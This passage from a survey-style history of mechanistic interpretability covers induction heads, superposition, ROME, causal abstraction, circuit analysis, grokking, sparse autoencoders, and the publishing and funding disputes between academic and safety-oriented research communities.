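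Olsson and colleagues had no such deletions for the full-scale models and only about 15 saved versions of each from training, so they call their evidence for large models correlational. One alternative they take seriously is that models learn at this point in training to combine heads across layers in general, and that induction heads are only one of several results.

Some examples from the 13-billion-parameter model suggest that induction heads can do more than copy. One head that passed the test on random tokens also attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another matched patterns such as "month, then animal" and put about 65% of its attention on correct earlier examples.

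In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), university researchers ran the missing kind of experiment on somewhat larger models. Deleting all the induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and severely impaired one with 3 billion, while deleting the same number of other heads had little effect. The test used artificial sequences, so it does not show how much induction heads contribute on ordinary text. At ETH Zürich, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that the training of a simplified transformer stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head.

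### Five features in two dimensions

The trouble with neurons led to a third project. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked when a network will store more features than it has dimensions. The authors came from Anthropic and Harvard. Their simplest example compresses five features into two numbers and then tries to recover all five:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

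The input $x$ has five entries, one per feature, and $W$ maps each feature to a direction in a plane. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

The model stored more features when they were absent more often. When the five features were nearly always present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

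The pentagon arrangement can recover a single feature but can give the wrong answer when two are present. Its five directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart, with the features numbered in order around the pentagon. If only feature 1 is present, $W^\top W x$ is $(1, 0.31, -0.81, -0.81, 0.31)$. Setting every entry of $b$ to $-0.31$ and applying ReLU gives $(0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, which identifies the right feature, though with a smaller value. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the result is $(0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0)$, so feature 2 wrongly appears present while features 1 and 3 appear absent.

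Such clashes matter less when features are rare. If each of the five is present 20% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in 26% of inputs. At 10%, this falls to 8%, and storing three more features is worth the occasional error. Large networks also have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

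Elhage and colleagues had shown that superposition occurs in a trained toy model. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real models, which Cammarata disputes. Theorists still use the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies when it stores some features in overlapping directions and drops others, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features in real networks have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

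### Locating a fact and rewriting it

University researchers were meanwhile asking where language models store facts. For *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion in Israel studied GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL.

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the lists of numbers representing the tokens of "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one activation, or a few neighbouring ones, from the clean run. The further the probability recovers, the more the restored activations contribute to the answer. Repeating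 this for every token and layer maps where the information is.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

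They then tested the idea by changing facts. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one of an MLP's matrices $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v$ for each key $k$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they calculate the key $k_*$ that the name produces and search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". The edit is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

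where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the formula is chosen to disturb the matrix's other memories as little as possible.

A good edit should also apply to paraphrases and leave facts about similar subjects unchanged. For example, changing Pierre Curie's field to medicine should not change Robert Millikan's. The table gives the success rate on each test for edits to GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning, the baseline, continues training the model on the new statement. The constrained version limits how far the weights can move.

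| Method | New statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME nearly meets the safety criterion of correcting a model better than a simpler method does. But it changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to another city, a model asked for a famous landmark in Seattle may still name the Space Needle. Fifteen volunteers also judged text from models edited with ROME somewhat less fluent than text from models edited with constrained fine-tuning.

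Edits worked best at the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), at Google Research and the University of North Carolina, tested this on individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J completed correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best for the facts that tracing places at the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative ($-0.13$), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

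ROME's high success rate can't fully explain why tracing added so little. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little failure for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, where success varied more. Tracing still added at most 3.2%, and that was on an artificial task designed to resemble causal tracing.

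Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit at one layer can override what another contributes. They still see some value in causal tracing, which showed that the last token of the subject matters. ROME works better on average when it targets that token. But a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact. ROME's successors continued to rely on causal tracing, according to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024).

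### Testing a whole algorithm by causal abstraction

Geiger tested an algorithm against BERT in 2020. In 2021, he and colleagues at Stanford developed the approach into a general method, *causal abstraction*. As Saphra and Wiegreffe explain it, a causal model can be a faithful simplification of the true one. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate values, matches each value to a location in the network, and checks that a change at that location has the same effect as changing the value.

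Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. The network answers 6 when given 1, 2 and 3, and 15 when given 4, 5 and 6. The researcher takes the activation that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers in the second run, which should be 9, and replaces the matching activation in the first run with it. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer $9 + 3 = 12$. The hypothesis's score is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer.

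In 2021 Geiger's group applied this to BERT, whose base version has about 110 million parameters. They tested whether the model follows a logical procedure when it compares sentences containing words like "every", "some" and "not". BERT matched parts of the procedure, while a simpler LSTM model matched none.

By 2023 researchers were applying the method to much larger models. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues at Stanford used it to study how Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, judged whether a price fell between two limits. They found directions in its activations that behaved like two yes-or-no values, one for whether the price was above the lower limit and one for whether it was below the upper limit.

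They found these directions by training a search procedure, which has the same problem Hewitt and Liang had raised about probes. A flexible enough search might produce a match that reflects the search more than the model. Still, unlike a probe's accuracy, a hypothesis of this kind makes a definite prediction for every swap.

### One sentence in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain fully one natural behaviour of a real language model. They worked at Redwood Research, an independent non-profit, and one of them was also at UC Berkeley. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters and 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary".

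Activation patching shows how the model chooses "Mary". The researcher measures the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". The researcher then runs a second sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and saves each head's contribution. Next, the researcher reruns the original sentence but replaces one head's contribution with the saved one. If the score difference falls, that head was helping to choose "Mary".

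Wang and colleagues refined this by replacing only what one head passes to one later part of the model, so that they could work backwards from the answer. They began with the heads that affect the final scores directly. Some of these, at the word "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it. They then patched what earlier heads pass to these copying heads and found heads that steer them away from "John". Patching one step further back showed that these heads get their information from others that detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before.

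The complete circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Previous-token | 2 | Record which token came before, for the induction heads |
| Induction | 4 | Also detect the repetition |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Turn attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
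| Negative name-mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" when name-movers are missing |

The model therefore finds the names, discards the repeated one and copies the remaining one. Induction heads, which Anthropic had found in models without MLPs, appeared here as parts of a larger circuit.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit reproduced the behaviour on its own (faithfulness), included everything the model uses (completeness), and contained no unnecessary heads (minimality). On its own, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's average difference between the two names' scores. The tests exposed gaps, especially in completeness, and the sentences all came from a few templates. GPT-2 small names the right person only about 80% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task for this reason, since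 an explanation of how the model succeeds should also help to show when it fails.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda had left Anthropic by the time he published *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) with two other independent researchers and two from UC Berkeley. They trained a one-layer transformer with just over 200,000 parameters to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network was trained on 30% of all possible pairs and soon memorised them. It did badly on the rest for thousands of training steps, then suddenly got almost all of them right. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues investigated what the network had learned and when.

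It had learned to add by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 hours is a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network represents its inputs $a$ and $b$ as positions on several circles at once. For a circle with frequency $w$, it combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

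The score for each possible answer $c$ is then roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

with positive weights $\alpha_k$. Every cosine in the sum equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer, so that answer gets the highest score. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies. Removing them ruined its performance, while removing everything else did no harm.

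Nanda and colleagues could then track the mechanism through training. It grew steadily while the network still failed on new pairs, and the sudden improvement came as the network discarded what it had memorised. Olsson and colleagues had worried that dangerous abilities might also appear abruptly. In this case, examining the network's internals would have given advance warning, but only to researchers who already knew the finished mechanism. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues at MIT also found in 2023 that small changes to the architecture can lead a network to learn a different algorithm for the same task.

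### How far the methods differed

Every group tested its explanations by intervening on activations. Anthropic deleted heads, Meng and colleagues restored activations in a damaged run, and the Stanford and Redwood researchers swapped activations between inputs. These methods are close to what Vig and Geiger had done in 2020. Meng and colleagues present causal tracing as an application of Vig's method, and Belinkov worked on both papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe stress this continuity, but they credit the work on induction heads with describing how pairs of heads interact, since earlier studies had described predictable heads one at a time.

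Elhage and colleagues state in their 2021 framework that most of their mathematical observations were not new, and that their work differed from earlier studies of attention heads mainly in seeking a complete mechanistic account. Their results also help with the older dispute about attention weights. An induction head's attention weights explain many predictions quite well, but someone who looked only at attention weights would misunderstand the previous-token head, which helps determine where another head attends.

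The clearest difference was in how researchers chose and approached a model. Researchers at Anthropic, and Nanda in later work, trained small models specifically to analyse them, reading the weights and tracking how the models changed during training. This produced nearly complete accounts, but of models that nobody uses. University researchers usually took a finished model that people did use, stated a hypothesis and counted how often it held over a dataset, which explained the model only partially. The Redwood group also took a finished model, but tried to explain an entire behaviour.

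The groups differed less in model size than one might expect. Anthropic's largest model in these studies had 13 billion parameters, about twice as many as Alpaca or GPT-J, and its causal evidence came from its smallest models. Mechanistic researchers were also not always the stricter group. Geiger and others have since proposed reserving "mechanistic" for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude induction heads, which are only one part of such a path.

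The researchers were also in contact. Elhage and colleagues thanked Hase for detailed feedback on the 2021 framework, and they also thanked Buck Shlegeris, who later worked on the Redwood circuit. An AI alignment grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy helped pay for ROME. The communities stayed apart in large part because they published in different places and read different people's work.

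## How the communities published and why they clashed, 2020 to 2026

By 2022, researchers at Anthropic, Redwood and several universities were running closely related experiments on language models, but they did not agree on which ones counted as mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of the term and argue that it came to describe the researchers more than their methods.

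### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The table applies the four meanings to the 2020 experiment in which Vig and colleagues traced gender bias through GPT-2, and to a probe that a MATS fellow might train without intervening on the model.

| Meaning | What it covers | Vig's experiment | The fellow's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms between a network's input and output | Yes | No |
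| Broad technical | Any research on a model's activations or weights | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic community | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes | Yes |

The narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic" is closest to the word's origin. A causal mechanism is a function that turns causes into effects, so a researcher has to show how activations inside the network produce the output. The work on induction heads meets this standard, but a study that only compares prompts with answers does not, because it doesn't examine the activations.

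In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Their description did not limit the methods, and later researchers applied the term to almost any inspection of a model's internals.

The cultural meanings came from the community that formed around this work. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He classified activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to Meng and colleagues' work on ROME, but classified ROME itself as non-mechanistic. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher at MIT, wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to lie mainly in "the authors' social network".

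Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to the two communities by the lead authors' backgrounds, so their sorting alone cannot show that the word "mechanistic" marks a social group. Nanda's guide is better evidence because he was part of the mechanistic community. He may have meant that editing a model differs from explaining it, but Meng and colleagues did both in the same paper.

### Journals, company websites and forums

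University language researchers published mainly through ACL conferences and workshops, where other researchers review a paper before it appears. The Circuits group first published in Distill, a journal that tried to make review more open. Each article had a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where reviewers posted comments that anyone could read (Distill, 2018). Some articles included notebooks that let readers rerun the analysis in a web browser.

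Volunteer editors spent more than 50 hours on some of Distill's early articles, and several of them burned out. In July 2021 they began a one-year hiatus, which they warned might last indefinitely. They also gave other reasons for the hiatus (Distill, 2021). Editors had to mentor authors and then decide whether to accept their articles. Some readers suspected favouritism when editors published in their own journal, so the editors held back several of their own articles that they thought valuable. They also no longer believed that a journal made institutions take unusual formats more seriously, and they recommended that most researchers self-publish.

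Olah helped draft that announcement, and at Anthropic he and his colleagues did what it recommended. They publish long articles with interactive diagrams on the company's own website, Transformer Circuits, along with shorter updates on unfinished work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat the results like something a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

In one such remark from that update, Anthropic's researchers described two features that both seemed to stand for green. When the model answered a question about the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned the codes that programmers use for colours. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change the model's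 answer. They scored the position of the right feature from 0 (ranked first) to 1 (ranked last), so guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that most strongly activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw which tokens each feature promoted and which later features it was connected to. Ten groups are too few to establish much, but enough to give another researcher an idea to try.

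Independent researchers mostly wrote on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites popular with people worried about risks from AI. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most mechanistic research before mid-2023 appeared on blogs and forums like these, on chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops, and seldom reached academic venues or even preprint servers. Some of it circulated only in conversation. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), from the AI safety start-up Conjecture, summarises discussions among researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and DeepMind, and some independent researchers. The participating organisations it lists include no university.

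As a result, many university researchers did not know that a second community was growing. Mechanistic researchers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

### What review and blogs each do well

Self-publication is faster than peer review. Sharkey and colleagues released their review of open problems in January 2025, and the peer-reviewed version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. Preprints spare readers most of that wait, but for years ACL restricted preprints of papers under review, which discouraged some mechanistic researchers from submitting. ACL dropped the restriction in 2024. Self-publication also avoids conference page limits, so Elhage and colleagues could use as much space as they needed to explain how to read a transformer's matrices.

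It is harder to compare how well the two systems correct errors. Reviewers can catch mistakes before anyone relies on them and can make authors respond to criticism from other groups. Distill's editors doubted that reviewers catch many mistakes, since most reviewers have too many papers to read and most papers interest only a few people. In the editors' experience, reviewers worked far harder on public discussions of a paper, where the community would see their comments and count them as a contribution.

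The editors preferred the informal comments that authors collect from colleagues before they publish. Colleagues do reply sooner and more helpfully, but they have usually read the same papers as the author, so they are less likely to notice an important one that the author has missed. A beginner may not have any colleagues to ask. The editors also warned that readers may regard joint work on one organisation's blog as mainly that organisation's, which can put off collaborators. Anthropic's site has this drawback, which the editors suggested avoiding by giving each article its own website.

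Outsiders' ability to repeat an experiment depends more on access to the model and code than on where the work was published. For example, anyone can rerun Redwood's experiments on GPT-2 small, but outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiments on its closed models.

Some researchers benefited from both systems. A Twitter thread spread Nanda's work on grokking among academics, and he and his colleagues also published it at a peer-reviewed conference.

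### Whether to publish at all

Some safety researchers opposed publication for a different reason. They feared that public interpretability research would speed up progress on *capabilities* (what an AI system can do) more than progress on *alignment* (whether it does what its developers intend).

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) argues that people who understand a system can usually improve it more easily. Hobbhahn and Chan found few examples of this at the time, since most advances in capability had come from broad ideas combined with trial and error. This did not reassure them much, because interpretability had not yet done much for alignment either. They thought it likely that any tool good enough to help with alignment would also help with capabilities.

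The best-known test case is H3, a language model design from December 2022. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, its inventors credited Anthropic's paper on induction heads as an inspiration. In an ordinary transformer, attention compares each of a text's $n$ tokens with all the tokens before it, so the computation grows with $n^2$. With H3 it grows more slowly, with $n \log n$. One commenter recalled that worries about H3 had helped to prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, but did not think the case proved much, because so few such designs go on to improve the best models.

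Another commenter on the H3 case argued that even a neutral discovery would do harm, because capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers and have an easier problem, so they would use it first. Someone else replied that capabilities may be easier because there are many ways to improve them, so one more would add little. But if nobody has a way to align a model, this person argued, a single workable one could help a great deal. Neither had data on how often each kind of insight occurs.

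Hobbhahn and Chan also collected signed opinions, which ranged widely:

- Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shares its results freely among its members and keeps them from everyone else.
- A contributor who signed as Lucius thought that alignment would require enough understanding to program something as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected that much insight to carry a high risk of massive gains in capability.
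- Casper pointed out that many techniques for making models more interpretable also make them perform worse, and thought it might be especially important to publish those. If work was too risky to publish, he thought it was often better not to do it.
- Nanda opposed secrecy, because he wanted a large field that included academics. He considered the indirect effects of a discovery too hard to predict, and told beginners to stop worrying about them.

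One commenter added that interpretability consists partly of software tools, and that tools get better when thousands of people use them and complain.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended sending risky results to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They warned against being reassured by a record of harmless publications, because a few decisions will account for most of the effect. Publishing five minor results without causing harm shows very little about what a major one would do.

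The case for secrecy depended on what interpretability might achieve later, and it gets stronger as the tools improve. But in 2023 the drawbacks of keeping results in a small circle were already clear. University researchers could not criticise work they had never seen, and they knew of earlier experiments that the newcomers had missed.

### The complaint of rediscovery

In February 2023, Casper's *EIS V* accused the safety community of reinventing and renaming existing research. Casper had recently co-written a survey of interpretability with 21 subsections. Only one covered circuits, and the safety community had done a significant part of the work in only four. He had often heard people in that community advise beginners to start a project rather than focus on reading the literature.

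Casper's most detailed example was superposition. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described the "entanglement" of representations among neurons in 2012, and by 2022 there was enough research on it for a survey. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used "superposition" to describe the lists of numbers that represent words with several meanings, such as "bank". Olah and colleagues used the same word in 2020, but barely discussed the research on entanglement. Casper believed they knew about that research, and noted that Elhage and colleagues covered related work much more thoroughly in 2022.

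The two terms differ slightly in meaning. Suppose a network stores one feature in the direction $(1, 1)$ and another in the direction $(1, -1)$. Each of its two neurons then responds to both features, so the features are entangled. But because the directions are perpendicular, a researcher can separate the features completely by rotating the axes. Rotation cannot do this in Elhage and colleagues' toy model with five features in two dimensions, so superposition is the harder problem. The idea of superposition predates that model, though. Casper cites a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe on how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

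Casper also criticised a 2022 method called contrast-consistent search, which trains a classifier without labels to predict from a model's activations when the model will say something dishonest. He found it promising, but it was a kind of probe, and the paper called it one without engaging with earlier research on probes. Such an omission can affect the science as well as who gets credit, because the earlier research contained warnings about what a probe's accuracy fails to show.

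University researchers made similar complaints on social media later that year. Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on reading and controlling a model's representations, but wrote that it failed to engage with about five years of work on the same topics. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi, another language researcher, pointed to a 2014 paper as a likely precedent for a result that others were treating as new.

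Some of the replies to Casper were reasonable. He had argued that explaining a network's mechanisms is much like program synthesis, in which software writes a program to fit a specification, and that the safety community had ignored that field. One commenter found the link possible but far from obvious, and thought it might be a reason for the community to pay more attention to program synthesis, but that "reinventing" was far too strong a word. Another defended reinvention because a new way of describing an old problem can be valuable. A third gave Casper another example, saying that users of causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing hypotheses about a network's mechanisms, did not seem to have engaged deeply with Geiger and colleagues' work on causal abstraction.

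The complaints about missing citations are better supported than the suggestion that the newcomers added little. For example, the newcomers' account of how induction heads work in pairs went beyond earlier studies of attention heads.

### How fellowships and grants brought in newcomers

Many of the newcomers had no background in language research, and some had none in machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS, a programme that began in 2021, as a key point of entry for them. Interpretability featured in 52% of the presentations by its winter 2023–24 cohort, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. MATS counts more than 160 papers by its fellows across all subjects.

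Fellows can apply for an extension to continue their research, and most who receive one work outside universities. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 36 of 50 applicants were accepted. About 45% of those accepted worked at a shared office for AI safety researchers in London, 11% at one in Berkeley, and the rest remotely. They had to find their own funding, which generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

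Open Philanthropy also funded MATS itself. In May 2025 it recommended $23.6 million over two years, according to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS, said it ran cohorts of 100 fellows twice a year and wanted to expand. In 2026 MATS moved to three programmes a year.

Open Philanthropy had encouraged this kind of research for some time. Its 2021 *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million over two years to applicants whether or not they worked at a university or company. Olah (2021), a researcher at a frontier company, wrote the section on interpretability and so helped define what the foundation would fund elsewhere.

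Some of the money went to people with academic backgrounds. Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern University $562,128 over two years for the work of David Bau, who co-developed ROME. According to Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work*, Geiger, who had developed causal abstraction at Stanford, received $737,000 over two years for his group, partly to teach newcomers by writing course materials on mechanistic interpretability and running a mentorship programme.

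Grants also gave language researchers a reason to adopt the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge this and add that students were asking for the subject too. They see a risk in depending on funders whose main concern is catastrophe from AI, since some of the money could disappear if those funders lose faith in interpretability.

There was also pressure in the other direction. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of MATS fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, which suggests that forum posts alone were not enough.

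### Shared workshops and reviews

Belinkov had responded to the split by publicly inviting mechanistic researchers to submit to ACL venues. In December 2023 he and his co-organisers held a panel on the split at BlackboxNLP in Singapore. Nanda conceded there that his community had become more interested in academic conferences, but not in the specialised language venues.

His own work was an exception. BlackboxNLP's *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023) lists a talk by Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg on the representations inside a model trained on sequences, and includes mechanistic interpretability among the workshop's topics. The organisers accepted 46 of 66 submissions, including 17 extended abstracts. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 include new kinds of mechanistic work, such as a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

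Mechanistic researchers also created their own workshops, with help from academics. Max Tegmark of MIT opened the first New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop in 2024, and Wattenberg, of Harvard, gave the first keynote, according to the schedule from NEMI (2024). At the second, in August 2025, the senior programme committee included Andreas, who had joked about reinventing probes, and Najoung Kim, who had helped organise BlackboxNLP in 2023. NEMI (2025) lists Lee Sharkey of Goodfire as a keynote speaker alongside three university researchers. The third, in August 2026, received over 100 submissions and drew nearly 300 people, with Goodfire among the sponsors, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026).

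Several people from the earlier disputes, including Casper, Nanda and Geiger, co-wrote the joint review led by Sharkey, then at Apollo Research. In August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic organized a meeting of academic and industry researchers called "Interpretability: the next 5 years". Like the workshops of 2023, it was by invitation, but participants could write short papers for it. Christopher Potts of Stanford publicly posted a draft of his, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025).

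The largest gatherings took place at the main machine-learning conferences. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Barez, Chan and colleagues, announced a one-day event at ICML in July 2024, with Nanda and Tegmark among the organisers and an opening talk by Bau. A second workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, attracted more than 600 people. The third, at ICML 2026 in Seoul, invited work at any stage, including papers already accepted by the main conference or under review elsewhere (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026), so researchers could present to this community without giving up a formal publication.

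The organisers' definition of the field had also broadened. In 2024 they defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse-engineering trained networks to understand their algorithms and internal structure. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the proposal for the 2026 event, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno call it the study of how neural networks function. That definition would cover nearly everything language researchers had done since 2016. The organisers planned the 2026 programme around a newer disagreement, between supporters of pragmatic interpretability and supporters of ambitious interpretability.

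## Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the cost of studying large models, 2023 to 2025

The toy model stored five features in two dimensions. If real networks also store more features than they have dimensions, researchers need a way to find those features without knowing in advance what they are. In the autumn of 2023 two teams published the same solution, the sparse autoencoder. Frontier companies then applied it to their commercial models, and by 2025 Anthropic had developed a related method for tracing circuits, while the work had become much more expensive.

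### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation from the model under study, describes it with a few features from a large dictionary, and rebuilds the activation from that description. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe, the first half is an encoder. For an activation $a$, it computes how strongly each feature $i$ is present:

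$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot a + b_i)$$

This looks much like a row of linear probes, with one list of weights $e_i$ and one number $b_i$ per feature. The difference is that nobody supplies labels. The second half, the decoder, gives every feature a direction $d_i$ and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths, together with a constant list $c$:

$$\hat a = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, d_i$$

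Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activations:

$$L = \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the feature strengths tiny and the direction vectors very long.

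A small example shows why the sparsity penalty is necessary. Suppose the activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features, whose directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. Suppose also that the encoder uses these directions as its weights, and that $b_i$ and $c$ are zero. For the activation $(2, 0)$, the encoder computes the products 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative products to zero, so the strengths are $(2, 0, 0)$ and the decoder returns exactly $(2, 0)$.

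The strengths $(3, 1, 1)$ would also return $(2, 0)$, because the three directions add up to zero. So would $(4, 2, 2)$ and infinitely many others, all with the same reconstruction error as $(2, 0, 0)$. But with $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is 0.4 for $(2, 0, 0)$ and 1.0 for $(3, 1, 1)$, so training favours the description with a single active feature.

The sparsity penalty also distorts the result. If the first strength falls from 2 to 1.9, the error rises by 0.01 but the penalty falls by 0.02, so the strength that minimises their total is slightly too low. Templeton and colleagues call this *shrinkage* and believe it does significant harm. Overlap between features causes a further error. When the first two features are both present with strength 1, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the encoder returns about $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which identifies the right features but at half their strength.

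### Two teams, a few weeks apart

In September 2023 a small independent team posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, published in 2024). The team studied two of EleutherAI's open-weight Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. In its tests, the features the autoencoders learned were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. The team also used them to help pinpoint which features were responsible for a behaviour.

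Anthropic followed on 4 October with *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a far smaller network, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One of the network's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic's researchers trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. Their model was less realistic than the independent team's, but they could study their dictionaries more thoroughly.

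Bricken and colleagues had first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, and they explain why this failed. The reason can be shown with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore pushes the neuron toward responding to two kinds of input, even without superposition.

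The two parallel projects were connected. Both responded to the toy model of superposition, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge the independent team's interim reports. They also describe their autoencoder as similar to an earlier one by Lee Sharkey, a member of that team. Hoagy Cunningham, another member, was publishing with Anthropic by May 2024.

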